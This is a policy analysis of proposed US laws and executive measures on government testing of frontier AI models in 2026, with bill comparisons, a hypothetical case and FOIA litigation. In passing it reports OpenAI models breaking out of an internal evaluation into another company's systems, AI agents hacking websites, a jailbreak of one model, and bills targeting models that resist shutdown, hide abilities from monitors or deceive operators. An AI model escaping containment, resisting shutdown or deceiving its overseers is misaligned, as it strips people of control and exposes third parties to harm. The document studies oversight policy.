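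The NSA would send the developer guidance for "voluntary vendor actions", but the developer could release the model after 21 days whatever the testers had found. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, calls this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". It points out that a release would not have to wait for the NSA to finish, and that the bill has no procedure for settling disagreements over test results.

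A developer that withheld a model from testing would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. The minimum fine would total $36.5 million over a year, which a large AI company could afford, but the bill sets no maximum. The attorney general would first have to give the developer seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access to it. A company that had already published the model's weights could not withdraw it.

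Some of the drafting is rough. NIST would have to open a register of frontier models within 90 days, but the board that decides which models qualify would not have to meet until day 120. Warner also tells the NSA to use resources provided under Biden's revoked AI order, probably because he adapted an older text.

The bill went to the Commerce Committee, according to Policy Soup's *Improve the tracking and processing of security and safety incidents and risks*. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* lists no co-sponsors as of late August, so none of the other four signatories of the August letter had co-sponsored it by then. King & Spalding thought the bill was unlikely to pass in its existing form before the session ended.

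### Hawley and Blumenthal's testing programme

Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. Their bill would have the Energy Department test AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual arithmetic steps). The department could propose a different definition of the systems covered, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution.

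Developers would have to take part in the programme and, on request, supply a model's code, training data and weights. The department would run classified tests to estimate how likely the model is to escape human control, help an adversary build weapons, or deceive the people operating it. A developer that didn't take part could not release its model, and would pay at least $1 million a day if it did.

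These tests would also have no pass mark. The department would give the developer a report on the risks and safeguards it had found, and the developer could then release the model. Hawley and Blumenthal meant the programme to gather evidence for a later law. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend permanent oversight, including licensing requirements. If superintelligence seemed likely, the department would also have to develop options that could include "potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

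Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) objected that mandatory disclosure backed by fines was already "a de facto regulatory scheme" and was certain to grow into active regulation. The sponsors seem to intend that growth, since they ask for licensing proposals within a year. The review also notes that the bill provides no new funding, which is a more practical problem because the department would have to start testing within months.

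### The House bills

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require large AI companies to be able to suspend or shut down their models, but not to test them before release. Homeland Security could order a suspension or shutdown after an incident. Incidents include a model resisting shutdown, hiding its abilities from monitors, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended behaviour.

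Lieu cited the Hugging Face incident as a reason for the bill, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). But the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models broke out during an internal evaluation. Officials could argue that the evaluation stopped being a controlled test once the models were inside another company's computers. OpenAI could argue that it was still a controlled test, and the bill doesn't settle the question. The bill's title was also awkward because, as Politico noted, Secretary of State Rubio had just asked American diplomats to rebut foreign talk of a "kill switch" on American technology.

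Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* as a discussion draft in June and introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in July. Both proposals would instead rely on private auditors licensed by the Commerce Department. The auditors would judge whether a developer's safety plan and safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Auditors would report at least twice a year, but their reports would not have to coincide with a model's launch.

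The two sponsors revised their proposal substantially in seven weeks. The draft required audits of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act would require continuing assessment only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, though smaller developers would still need a yearly check that they follow their own safety plans. The deadline for reporting serious incidents fell from 15 days to 72 hours. The sponsors also added a power to stop models, which the draft's audit system lacked.

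Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, was the most disputed part of the draft. The draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called that a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The narrower FRONTIER Act would stop states only from imposing new duties on developers over risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, but its sponsors dropped the three-year limit.

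The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last 45 days, and a final order could last 90 days and be renewed. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order and disclose the information behind it. Each order would have to state the conditions for ending it. These terms cover much of what the senators requested for a company under restriction.

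### The measures compared

Executive Order 14409 appears first below, with the reported terms of the voluntary framework.

| | Executive Order 14409 | Warner's bill | Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | NSA and other agencies | NSA | Energy Department | Nobody | Private auditors licensed by Commerce | Private auditors licensed by Commerce |
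| Which models | Those highly skilled at cyber operations | Those with dangerous abilities, measured by a new board's tests | Those trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Those built with over $100 million of computing, at firms earning $500 million a year from them | Those trained with over 10²⁶ operations; full audits only at the largest firms | Those trained with over 10²⁶ operations; audits at firms with over $500 million in revenue |
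| When | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | At least 21 days before release | Before release, possibly from the start of training | After an incident | At least every six months | Twice a year |
| Power to block | None | None based on test results | Only if the developer does not take part | Yes, after an incident | Yes, for imminent catastrophic risk | No emergency power |
| Penalties | None | At least $100,000 a day | At least $1 million a day | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million and prison for defying an emergency order | Up to $1 million a day |
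| Appeal | None | Developer can contest registration | None | To Homeland Security, and to a federal appeals court | A hearing, then a federal court once an order is final | No emergency orders to appeal |
| Open-weight models | Reportedly exempt | Included | Included | Largely outside its scope | Included | Included |
| Preemption | None | None in its testing rules | None | None | State rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | State laws on model development, for three years |

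### One model under the order and the two Senate bills

A hypothetical closed model called Heron was trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and is very good at breaking into the control systems of power stations. Its developer plans to launch it on 1 October.

Under Executive Order 14409, the developer decides whether to ask the government if Heron is covered. If it asks, the NSA finds that Heron scores above the classified threshold. The developer may then let agencies examine it for up to 30 days and share it with trusted partners, perhaps including a power company. The testers report the danger, but the developer can still launch on 1 October. If the developer never asks, it can release Heron without anyone in government seeing it first. Either way, officials could still use export controls, as they did in June.

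Under Warner's bill, the developer would have to register Heron and give its weights to the NSA by 10 September. Power companies could test Heron against copies of their systems in a secure environment. The NSA would send its guidance, but the developer could ignore the guidance and launch on time. If the developer refused access and launched anyway, the attorney general would give it a week to withdraw Heron and give the NSA access. Thirty days of fines at the minimum rate would total $3 million.

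Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, Heron would qualify because of the computing power used to train it, regardless of its abilities. The Energy Department could ask for its code, training data and weights well before September. The department would test Heron and report the danger, but the developer could again launch it. Thirty days of non-compliance would cost the developer at least $30 million. The bill sets no deadline for the tests and does not define when a developer has finished taking part, so an official could keep asking for material and the developer would not know whether it could legally launch on 1 October. The developer would also have no special right of appeal.

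Small changes to Heron would change which measures cover it. If better methods let the developer train it with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would not apply, even though Heron could hack just as well. If it were poor at hacking but gave expert help with a biological weapon, the two bills would cover it but the order would not. If the developer planned to publish the weights, the reported exemption would keep Heron out of the voluntary review, but both bills would still apply.

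Both Senate bills would have ensured that the government knew about Heron before launch, but neither would have let officials stop the launch because of what they learned. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, went further, proposing to halt construction of AI data centres until Congress passed a law under which the government would review and approve AI products before release, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026).

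### The case for a law, and the case against

A law would have brought the durability that the senators wanted, though some of the proposed requirements would not have lasted long. If Congress had passed the Great American draft in late 2026, its audit rules would have lapsed in late 2029, less than a year into the next president's term.

A law could also settle who may stop a model, which would avoid another dispute like the one over Lutnick's use of export rules. Lieu told Politico he wanted the government to have "clear authority and process". Developers would benefit too, because they would know which official to persuade and where to appeal.

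Warner's bill would require 21 days, fewer than the 30 that the administration asks for under its voluntary system, so it might be faster for a company that already cooperates. The delay that critics usually object to would fall mainly on developers that would otherwise have skipped the review, and on users waiting for their models.

Cairncross's objection that rules quickly become outdated is more serious, and it applies to the fixed threshold in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computing power. The FRONTIER Act has a worse version of this problem, because officials could raise its computing threshold but never lower it. Warner avoids the problem by leaving the tests to a board that can revise them. However, a developer might then begin training a model without knowing whether the board will count it as a frontier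 model by the time it is ready.

Some tests would have to stay secret under any of these laws, which would make it harder for a company to prove a finding wrong. Warner's board would help a little, because outside experts with clearances could see the tests and object to bad ones. Hawley and Blumenthal call for independent assessments only "to the extent feasible".

The agencies would also need enough skilled people. Neil Chilson counted six model releases in three months, which gives a rough idea of the workload. If all six qualified and the NSA tested each for 21 days, that would make 126 days of testing in a 91-day quarter, so the agency would be testing one or two models at a time. This seems manageable for the NSA unless several launches come close together. Beginning within 90 days with no new money would be harder for the Energy Department. Obernolte and Trahan's draft, by contrast,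 authorised $100 million a year for CAISI.

The Senate bills pose the greatest risk to smaller firms because they have no revenue threshold. Hawley and Blumenthal's definition of a developer includes anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system, so a startup that adapted a large open-weight model could face fines of $1 million a day. The House measures exempt small companies from the heaviest requirements, but could therefore miss a dangerous model built by one of them.

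### Would officials become more predictable?

Warner's bill and the Hawley and Blumenthal bill would do little about the main complaint in the August letter, because neither limits the use of export controls. Even if either bill had already been law, Lutnick could have signed the June directive after the developer had completed every test.

The FRONTIER Act would change more, because it would make emergency orders the only way anyone in the government, including the president, can restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk. Before issuing a final order against Fable 5, Lutnick would have had to explain in writing how a jailbreak that turned up a few minor software flaws could contribute to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. He would have struggled to do so with the evidence now public.

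He could still have acted on the first night, because a provisional order needs only a "preliminary determination". Courts could not review that order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. The June suspension lasted eighteen days, which is within the 45-day limit, so both of Anthropic's models could have been suspended for as long without a judge reviewing the order. But Anthropic would have received written reasons and known the conditions for restoring the models.

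The limit on other powers also has a gap. It applies only when an official acts substantially because of imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick had cited foreign military intelligence in June, and a future secretary could claim that this was separate from catastrophic risk and use export controls as before. The bill also doesn't require the secretary to publish the methods for judging a model. Officials must apply any published methods before making a final finding, which gives them a reason not to publish.

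A statute would make officials more predictable only where it limited their choices. Congress could improve the FRONTIER Act by requiring that testing methods be published and by covering every national security restriction on a frontier model. Officials would lose some freedom to respond to unforeseen dangers, but that seems acceptable if they keep a short-term emergency power.

### What the companies wanted

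Anthropic asked for more government power than Warner proposed. Quartz (2026) reported that on 10 June the company called on Congress to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay dangerous releases. Its proposed computing threshold was 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. Yet Warren and Blumenthal listed Anthropic among the companies that objected to the mandatory White House draft in May. The company may have disliked that plan more than mandatory testing in general, but the June proposal doesn't show why it objected.

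Leading AI companies also proposed an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to King & Spalding. FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under a federal regulator's supervision. Treasury Secretary Bessent had reportedly discussed the idea with companies. An industry body could hire engineers at market salaries and update its tests faster than Congress can amend a law. But its members would pay for it and know more about the models than the officials supervising it, so the government would need the power to overrule it.

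A developer can benefit from compulsory testing if its rivals must submit too. Under a voluntary system, a company that waits 30 days may lose customers to one that doesn't. Fixed rules for everyone would also have addressed part of OpenAI's complaint about the limited release of GPT-5.6. Companies therefore have a reason to support some law, though not necessarily one that lets officials block a release.

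### Senator Banks and unreleased models

In his 5 August letter to Bessent, Senator Jim Banks wanted the executive branch to improve its oversight of unreleased models, but he did not ask for a law. He quoted a report on an "undisclosed models loophole" by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. The institute argued that companies' best models are the ones they have just finished training, which only their staff know about.

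Banks raised the possibility of a "FINRA for AI" and requested a staff briefing within 60 days. He asked what the government most needs to know about such models, how hard it would be for China to steal their weights, and when AI would substantially speed up AI research. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) had made a similar point in May, arguing that tests of public products miss "the significant risks emerging inside frontier AI labs".

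He also suggested raising the subject with Beijing and asking China to match policies that are good for the United States even when it acts alone, because America loses nothing if China cheats. Better security against theft meets that condition, but a burdensome restriction that makes sense only if both countries keep to it, such as a limit on training, does not.

Two of the bills already addressed part of his concern. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, a company can count as a developer as soon as it takes steps to start training a large model for commercial use, so the Energy Department could ask about models that nobody outside the company has seen. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to report regularly on catastrophic risks from internal use and let the commerce secretary suspend that use in an emergency. Warner's 21-day rule would usually apply too late to address that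 concern.

Banks had also worked with Adam Schiff, one of the five signatories of the August letter, on a bill to relax competition law for AI safety. According to Steptoe's summary, rival developers could share information about security risks and agree to delay or limit the release of dangerous models, provided they gave written notice first. The bill would allow companies that now fear an antitrust case to hold a model back together, but would not require them to.

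## Did the administration answer?

The five senators asked the six officials to reply within 30 days of receiving the August letter, so the deadline fell around 2 September 2026. No reply by then or in the following three months is publicly known. Some or all of the officials may have answered privately. The senators had offered to accept a classified annex, which they could not have published.

Officials could have answered several of the nine questions by publishing the voluntary framework. But Axios reported on 4 August that the White House planned to give the details only to participating companies.

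### Attempts to get hold of the framework

The administration had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then more than two dozen advocates from the left and the right had asked for its release in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They wrote that the government has "a fundamental responsibility to share the parameters" of its reviews (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the August preview. Those developers have less at stake if the reported exemption for open-weight models is real, but they can't confirm it without reading the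 framework.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit legal group, tried to force the administration to release the document. On 7 August it filed a request under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. It wanted the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the system, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The group asked the court to make the agencies finish searching by 15 September and, by 30 September, release any records they could not lawfully withhold.

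The group also argued that the executive branch was now choosing "which companies can release their products and which customers get access". The claim about releases goes beyond the public evidence, because under Executive Order 14409 a developer can still release a model without the government's consent. The claim about customer access turned out to have more support.

The government quickly produced some documents. On 15 September, Gary Marcus reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), subtitled "Very partly", that it had handed over 132 pages. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, got the pages from Protect Democracy.

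That same day the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to the framework's text, the documents identifying trusted partners, the records showing the legal authority, and the terms AI companies had received for joining GOLD EAGLE, apparently the software-flaw clearinghouse that Trump's order created. The narrowed request did not include the classified tests, so they would remain secret even if Protect Democracy won everything it asked for.

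On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release anything more. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), which describes the refusal letter, reports that the office found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld them all. The Information reported that officials had declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. Whether officials broke that agreement depends on its terms, since they may have agreed only to process the request, not to release the records.

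### What the refusal gave away

Along with the letter, officials supplied a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the legal reason for withholding it. The index lists the framework as a seven-page Word document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated 31 July 2026. The date supports the White House official's statement in August that the framework was complete by the deadline. Seven pages also leave little room for detail, which is consistent with what sources told Axios: that the drafters had not defined "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

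In another 28 records, totalling 46 pages, officials told AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered frontier model before its release. One record is a letter from the Commerce Department and the rest are emails. The earliest is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies and five weeks before officials had a finished framework. The latest is dated 17 September, six weeks after the August announcement. The system was evidently in use, although officials have not said which models it covered.

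Officials said they withheld these records because they had derived the partners from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. This suggests that a developer sends in its customers' names and officials reply with the ones they have cleared. Trump's order describes the developer and the government choosing partners together, but under this process officials would make the final choice. That is close to the senators' complaint about access "limited to government-approved users", though it concerns early access and not the public launch.

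Secrecy is easiest to defend for these 28 records. Foreign hackers would learn from a published list which organisations hold an unreleased model with strong hacking skills, and each developer would learn who its rivals' customers are.

Withholding the framework is harder to defend. Officials invoked Exemption 1 of the Act, saying that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". That exemption covers only properly classified information, and in August a White House official had treated the framework as unclassified. Either somebody classified it later or the official spoke imprecisely. Officials also invoked Exemption 5, which protects several kinds of internal communication. If they mean the protection for advice given before a decision, they are treating the framework as preliminary, although the White House had called it complete.

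The last withheld record is a draft executive order from 24 May, three days after Trump cancelled the first signing ceremony. It includes a discussion between the cyber office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel about legal authority, and the government cites it as its record on the legal basis for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. Courts usually let agencies withhold drafts and lawyers' advice, so this refusal may well hold up in court. But it leaves the public with no official explanation of the government's authority to run the system, and a draft from May could not explain the June directive.

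Officials listed no record of the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of the exemptions. There is no publicly known later release of the framework's text, the tests or a list of reviewed models.

### The letter of 28 September

Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, neither of whom had signed the August letter, wrote to the Treasury on 28 September. According to 李丹's short account for Wallstreetcn, they asked the department to explain the secret, voluntary testing of advanced models and to say why the government had announced no federal investigation of the companies involved after the cyberattack by OpenAI's models.

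Asking the Treasury about testing made sense because it had helped build the review system. The Justice Department normally investigates computer crime, so the Treasury was a less obvious choice for the question about an investigation.

A week later, in their letter about lobbying, the two senators asked what the government's tests measure, which benchmarks testers use and what officials do when a model fails. The five senators had asked a similar question in August about the standards for restricting a model. Gold, who reported on the October letter, called it part of a "sustained push for answers". Warren and Blumenthal probably asked again because they had not received satisfactory answers, but it is unclear whether the five senators who signed the August letter had received any.

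### Trump's claim that existing powers are enough

Trump publicly defended his approach on 14 September, but not in reply to the senators. Industry figures had been warning that frontier models threatened national security, and some people were calling for a slowdown. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Trump posted, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" He called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

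He was right that the government has some power, as the June directive showed. But the senators had complained that there was no published standard, and a guardrail that consists of the president's judgment does not provide one.

The powers may also be narrower than Trump suggested. Just Security argues that Trump cited no statute in Executive Order 14409 that would support compulsory reviews, and that courts would quickly block an attempt to impose them without one. Officials used export controls in June to cut off users, but they have not shown that they can make a company submit a model for testing. Two weeks after Trump's post, Warren and Blumenthal were still asking about a criminal investigation.

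House Speaker Mike Johnson offered a different defence the next day. He said that companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", and that the United States would lose its lead over China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development. His objection to a moratorium doesn't justify keeping the rules of an existing review secret. Senator Josh Hawley, a fellow Republican, was glad that the administration was doing some informal testing but wanted "a little more process around it", which is roughly what the five Democrats had asked for.

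### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Johnson said on 15 September that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House. On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories and says Anthropic and Nvidia also joined the meeting, which accounts for the six companies.

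*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, board oversight and audits, including independent external ones. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said at the White House that the industry needed to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. Warren and Blumenthal noted in October that Zuckerberg had reportedly played a central part in shaping the accord, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had helped win over other companies.

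The accord has no legal force, and Kanchwala reports in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no binding rules. Trump called it morally binding, but Warren and Blumenthal dismissed that as no substitute for regulation. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

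Still, the accord could help with models that companies are testing internally, which the voluntary framework barely touches. A company that properly monitors its own laboratory is more likely to catch a break-in like the Hugging Face incident than the NSA is by reviewing a model submitted shortly before launch. But the companies may not do this monitoring, since nobody can fine them if they don't.

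The accord doesn't address the complaint in the August letter, because only the companies made promises. Officials didn't promise to give notice before restricting a model, to publish a standard or to hear an appeal. The White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine. If Just Security is right about the limits of presidential power, binding regulation would probably require an act of Congress, and the five senators had wanted to start with one.

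### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", to "ensure that America continues to lead the world" in AI (quoted in Benbrook, 2026, *Trump announces leadership of AI task force*). It is also meant to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. Most of these groups had no part in the voluntary framework, so seriously consulting them would address some of the advocates' complaint.

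Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission shares the leadership (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Neither man had received the August letter. The task force has four leaders, and Trump did not say what powers they would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). It had formally adopted its charter by 15 October (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026).

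Trump's announcement added at least two offices to the seven bodies the senators had asked about, and it did not settle how they all relate to one another. It might make it a little easier for the senators to question officials, though, because three of the five sit on the Intelligence Committee, which oversees Clayton's office.

### The nine questions on the public record

By early December, officials had not fully answered any of the nine questions in public. Some of the partial answers below come from rules and statements that predate the August letter.

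| What the senators asked about | Status | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for restricting a model (1) | Unanswered | Trump's order describes a review but sets no standard for a restriction, and officials withheld the framework |
| Responsible agencies (3) | Partly answered | The order assigns some roles, and the index shows the cyber office handling partner lists |
| Independent experts (4) | Unanswered | The accord promises outside audits of companies, not a role in designing the government's tests |
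| Criteria for lifting restrictions (6) | Unanswered | Lutnick gave reasons for one company in June but no general rule |
| Legal authority for restrictions (2) | Unanswered | Trump named no law in September, and officials withheld the record on legal authority |
| Informal demands to change a model (7) | Unanswered | No official has published a legal basis or a procedure for recording such demands |
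| A company's right to reply and appeal (5) | Partly answered | Export rules allow an appeal, but no procedure is public for the framework |
| Protecting customers' access (8) | Partly answered | Approved partners can get models early |
| The risk of pushing customers toward Chinese AI (9) | Unanswered | Officials have published no assessment |

Of the administration's answers about how officials judge a model, the one about agencies is the closest to complete. The order specifies who builds the tests and who decides which models are covered, but not who decides to restrict a model. Tech Policy Press also asks what happens when the 30 days run out, which is a fair question after the limited release of GPT-5.6.

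On legal authority, no official has said publicly whether the administration would again use export controls as it did once before. An official might point to the statute Lutnick cited in June, but that explains only the earlier use. The withheld emails don't answer the question about informal demands either, because they concern who may use a model, not how a developer must change it.

The administration's answer on customers' access is the least complete of its three partial answers. A power company on the approved list may get a new model before its competitors do, but nothing published would stop officials from suspending the model a week later. Foreign customers know even less. Conner noted in October that it was still unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

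Some of these answers would be hard to give without exposing a test or a partner's name. But officials could say, without giving attackers useful information, who signs a restriction, how long an emergency order lasts and where a company can appeal.

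## What became of the push for mandatory testing after August?

Congress had not passed a law requiring AI testing by early December 2026. Two Republican senators and a Democrat came close to proposing one in September, but their talks stalled. One of the Republicans, Ted Cruz of Texas, then blocked a bill from Mark Warner in the last week before the Senate left for the elections. By November some Democrats wanted to ban certain kinds of AI.

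### The talks between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar

Pressure on Congress grew in the second week of September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation. According to Rozen's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), he left partly because AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before 2030. On 14 September, AI stocks fell worldwide after leaders of some of the largest companies called for slower development.

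John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican majority leader, was already negotiating a bill with Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that the senators might introduce their bill the following week.

Aides and lobbyists described the draft to Reuters. It would place a "duty of care" on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm. The commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking those steps, and could send government auditors to test its products. The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of a model it considered unsafe, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). The developer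 could challenge that decision in federal court.

None of the testing bills pending in August combined government testing with the power to block a release based on the results. The draft would also have given companies the appeal that the August letter requested, and a judge would have heard it instead of the officials who had imposed the restriction.

But a duty of care is a vague standard, and Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". Such a duty doesn't go out of date as a fixed test score does, but developers would find it harder to tell before launch whether their models will pass. The five senators had complained about that kind of uncertainty.

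If the draft had been law in June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick could have demanded that Anthropic justify the safeguards on Fable 5 and sent auditors to try Amazon's jailbreak. Anthropic could have pointed to its thousands of hours of testing before launch. The negotiators had not settled whether Lutnick, if he still wanted the model withdrawn, would have needed a judge's approval first or Anthropic would have had to sue afterwards. This would have mattered because the June directive lasted eighteen days, so a lawsuit that took a month would have come too late to help.

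The draft bill might not have covered Fable 5. Cruz wrote on X that it would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test models for cyberattack capabilities too. Amazon's finding and the Hugging Face incident both concerned hacking, so a law limited to Cruz's two examples would not have covered the events that prompted the August letter.

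As part of the bargain, the draft would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design a biological weapon. On 16 September, twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Thune and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. Their letter, published by ARI (2026), asked for standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that would let states add stricter rules.

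### Why the talks stalled

*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that by 11 September the negotiators were disagreeing over how far the bill should go. The House was due to sit for only one week before the elections on 3 November, and the Senate for three. On 16 September, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for acting before the elections as "essentially shut". *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that on 29 September it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the elections.

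Newsquawk (2026), a financial news service, relayed a Punchbowl report that the three senators had been close to a bill until disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The summary gives no details of the disagreements. Anthropic had asked in June for mandatory tests and a government power to block releases, so it may have objected to particular terms and not to the idea of a law. If the report is right, one company's objections held up a bill that the majority leader was helping to write. That gives some support to Democrats who complain about the industry's influence, though a Democrat was among the negotiators.

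Republican leaders outside the talks offered little help. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess. President Trump claimed that existing powers were sufficient, which suggested that he would not sign a bill. Thune, however, disagreed that safety rules would make America lose its lead, and told reporters that Congress could put guardrails around the gravest threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead".

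Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal instead asked congressional leaders for a floor vote on their own bill, which called for testing by the Energy Department, in a letter that Solender reported on 15 September. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote, citing AI agents that had hacked into public websites. The U.S. Senate had referred their bill to the Commerce Committee almost a year earlier. Warner's July bill had gone to the same committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th)* (2026). Cruz, who chaired the committee, was negotiating a third testing bill.

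### Warner's second bill and Cruz's objection

On 29 September, Warner sought unanimous consent for a new bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Unanimous consent lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote, but any senator can block it by objecting. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

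The bill provided for an AI Safety Board and for access to frontier models 45 days before release. Warner's July bill, as PolicyRisk summarises it, would have given the NSA at least 21 days. The longer period would give testers more time to find problems and developers more time to fix them, but more reviews would be under way at once. Neil Chilson counted six releases in three months. At that rate, 45-day reviews would require 270 days of testing in a 91-day quarter, so about three models would be under review at a time. Companies that had reportedly wanted the voluntary review cut to 14 days would have been unlikely to welcome a 45-day one.

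Like the 21-day rule, the 45-day deadline counts back from release, so it might not have brought testers in before the Hugging Face incident.

Cruz had his own bill to protect. He wanted a federal standard to "address the burgeoning patchwork of state laws" and to give "independent judges" a role in AI safety, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). If he had let Warner's bill through, Democrats would have had less reason to accept preemption in return for testing, which probably helps explain his objection.

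One objection is enough to block a request for unanimous consent, so the result doesn't show how many senators opposed the bill. Warner can hardly have expected such an important bill to pass unopposed, but his request put a Republican's refusal on record five weeks before an election in which Warner had made AI a central issue. Two of his less contentious bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate. On 1 October he said he would keep pushing the AI bill, but he expected Congress to be away until after the elections.

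### Cantwell's framework

Cantwell published her own plan on 7 October, as a set of six principles without bill text. A committee aide said the plan might become several bills and that the aim was to win Republican support. Roll Call reported that Cantwell had no part in negotiating Thune's bill, although Reuters' sources said she had commented on it.

NIST would write "clear, transparent, measurable" standards for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) lists the dangers the standards would have to address, including cyberattacks, biological and nuclear weapons, and agents that escape from secure testing environments. Developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed it met the standards. Government and outside experts would also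 test models continuously.

The audit is the most demanding part of Cantwell's plan because the model would have to pass it, which neither Warner's July bill nor Hawley and Blumenthal's would require. The Trump administration had ruled out anything like this in Executive Order 14409 by disclaiming any "preclearance" requirement. The plan was also a change of position for Cantwell, who had co-sponsored a Republican bill for voluntary testing standards earlier in 2026.

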